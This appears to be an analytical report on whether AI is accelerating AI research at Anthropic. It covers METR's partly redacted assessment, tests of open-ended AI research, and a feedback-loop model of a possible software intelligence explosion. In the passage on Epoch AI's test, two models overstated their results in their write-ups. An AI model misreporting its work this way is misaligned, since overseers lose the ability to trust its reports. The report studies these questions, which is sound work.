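Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. METR's separate review of Anthropic's August risk report found that the public version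 understated how much progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR saw no evidence of limits on algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it isn't confident about these limits, and its view of them changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic was also still adding chips, and a company whose compute keeps growing might never run into a shortage that would slow it down if its chip supply were fixed.

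### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company meets if it either observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. On November 10, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

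The statement is evidence that people with access to the redacted data expect AI to speed up research considerably. It doesn't show that the loop is self-sustaining, because the policy's threshold concerns the speed of progress. A company could meet that threshold with a large speed-up that would fade if it stopped adding staff and chips.

### Tests of open-ended research

METR's finding is about well-specified tasks, and AI does best when someone else has set the goal. For example, Anthropic asks each new model it releases to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast.

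Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose what to do next. Favaro and Clark describe 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took a wrong turn. They showed various models the work up to that point, asked each for the next step, and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. The judge preferred the best model's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice was poor, the results don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers, but the improvement between models is still informative.

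In one longer project, agents running on Claude investigated whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve in about a week of work. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

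AI has done much worse when it had to invent a major advance. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

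*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's own tests include research debugging problems that GPT-6 fails but experienced people solve in hours or days.

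These tests are small, covering one training method and two research questions, and newer models may do better. They also measure AI working alone, while METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. A model can greatly help a researcher who already knows which method to try, even if it would never have come up with that method itself. The tests therefore don't contradict METR's estimate, but they are evidence against the same loop continuing without people. In terms of the apple-picking model, AI makes the easy discoveries quickly, but people still have to make the hard ones.

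Favaro and Clark reply that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could supply most of the progress between major ideas even if it could not produce such ideas itself. How long that could last depends on how many smaller improvements each new idea makes possible.

### How the pace can double while the loop stays below the threshold

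A loop that can't sustain itself can still make progress much faster. Suppose its strength is 0.5. If hiring and new chips add 1% to research effort, the resulting improvement in AI adds another 0.5%, the next one 0.25%, and so on. The total approaches 2%, twice what the company added. As long as staff and compute keep growing steadily, the long-run pace of progress is:

pace with feedback = pace without feedback / (1 − strength of the loop)

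The table shows this pace and what happens if staff and compute stop growing. The last column assumes λ and β are both 1.

| Strength of the loop | Pace while staff and compute keep growing | Time each software doubling takes after they stop, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 100% more |
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | 68% more |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 41% more |
| 0.75 | 4 times | 19% more |
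| 1.2 | Keeps rising | 13% less |

Anthropic's staff and compute are still growing, so the middle column describes its situation. Whether a software intelligence explosion could happen depends on the last column, where that growth has stopped. If the loop's strength were 0.5 and the first doubling after growth stopped took four months, the next three would take about 5.7, 8 and 11.3 months. Progress would slow even though the same loop had doubled the company's pace while its staff and compute were growing.

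If Anthropic's pace has settled at its new level, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies a strength between about 0.23 and 0.67. A doubled pace implies about 0.4 if we count only the 80% of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration gives 0.56 if the fourfold uplift is accurate. These figures are reasonably close, but they can't confirm that the loop is below the threshold of 1. The formula assumes a steady pace, which a loop with a strength above 1 never reaches, so it can't detect such a loop. Progress that is now twice as fast could also still be accelerating towards ten times as fast.

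The rate of progress can also double for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster around April 2024, when AI did almost none of its own research. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. In a related analysis, Epoch AI found that two straight-line trends, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fitted most of its measures better than a single accelerating curve. METR also thinks that causes other than AI assistance played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

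Mowshowitz takes METR's report as a sign that full automation could be less than a year away if the trend continues. Even if that is right, the tasks that AI takes over last may determine whether the loop can run without growing inputs. If progress kept accelerating while hiring and chip purchases grew no faster, that would be better evidence of a strong loop, though hidden improvements in staff or data could produce the same pattern for a while.

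### Data that only the companies have

Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how AI companies divide their research spending, how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, and how many technical advances come from AI. Companies could publish the training compute of models released since 2024. They could also publish efficiency measurements at several scales, which would show how much of the efficiency growth depends on larger training runs, and list researchers separately from other staff in their headcounts.

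The hardest factor to measure is how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving randomly chosen staff access to a more capable model and comparing their productivity with everyone else's. The result would replace the self-reported fourfold figure, though it would still measure individuals and not the company. To learn how easily labour can replace experiment compute, companies could cheaply ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

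Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that companies also track how researchers spend their time, which would show which tasks people still have to do. They warn that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and provide little evidence about choosing research ideas. Because some of the figures are commercially sensitive, they suggest that companies report them confidentially to governments, which could then publish totals for the whole industry. These totals would reveal less about any one company's methods than the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report, but they could hide a feedback loop that had become self-sustaining at only one company.
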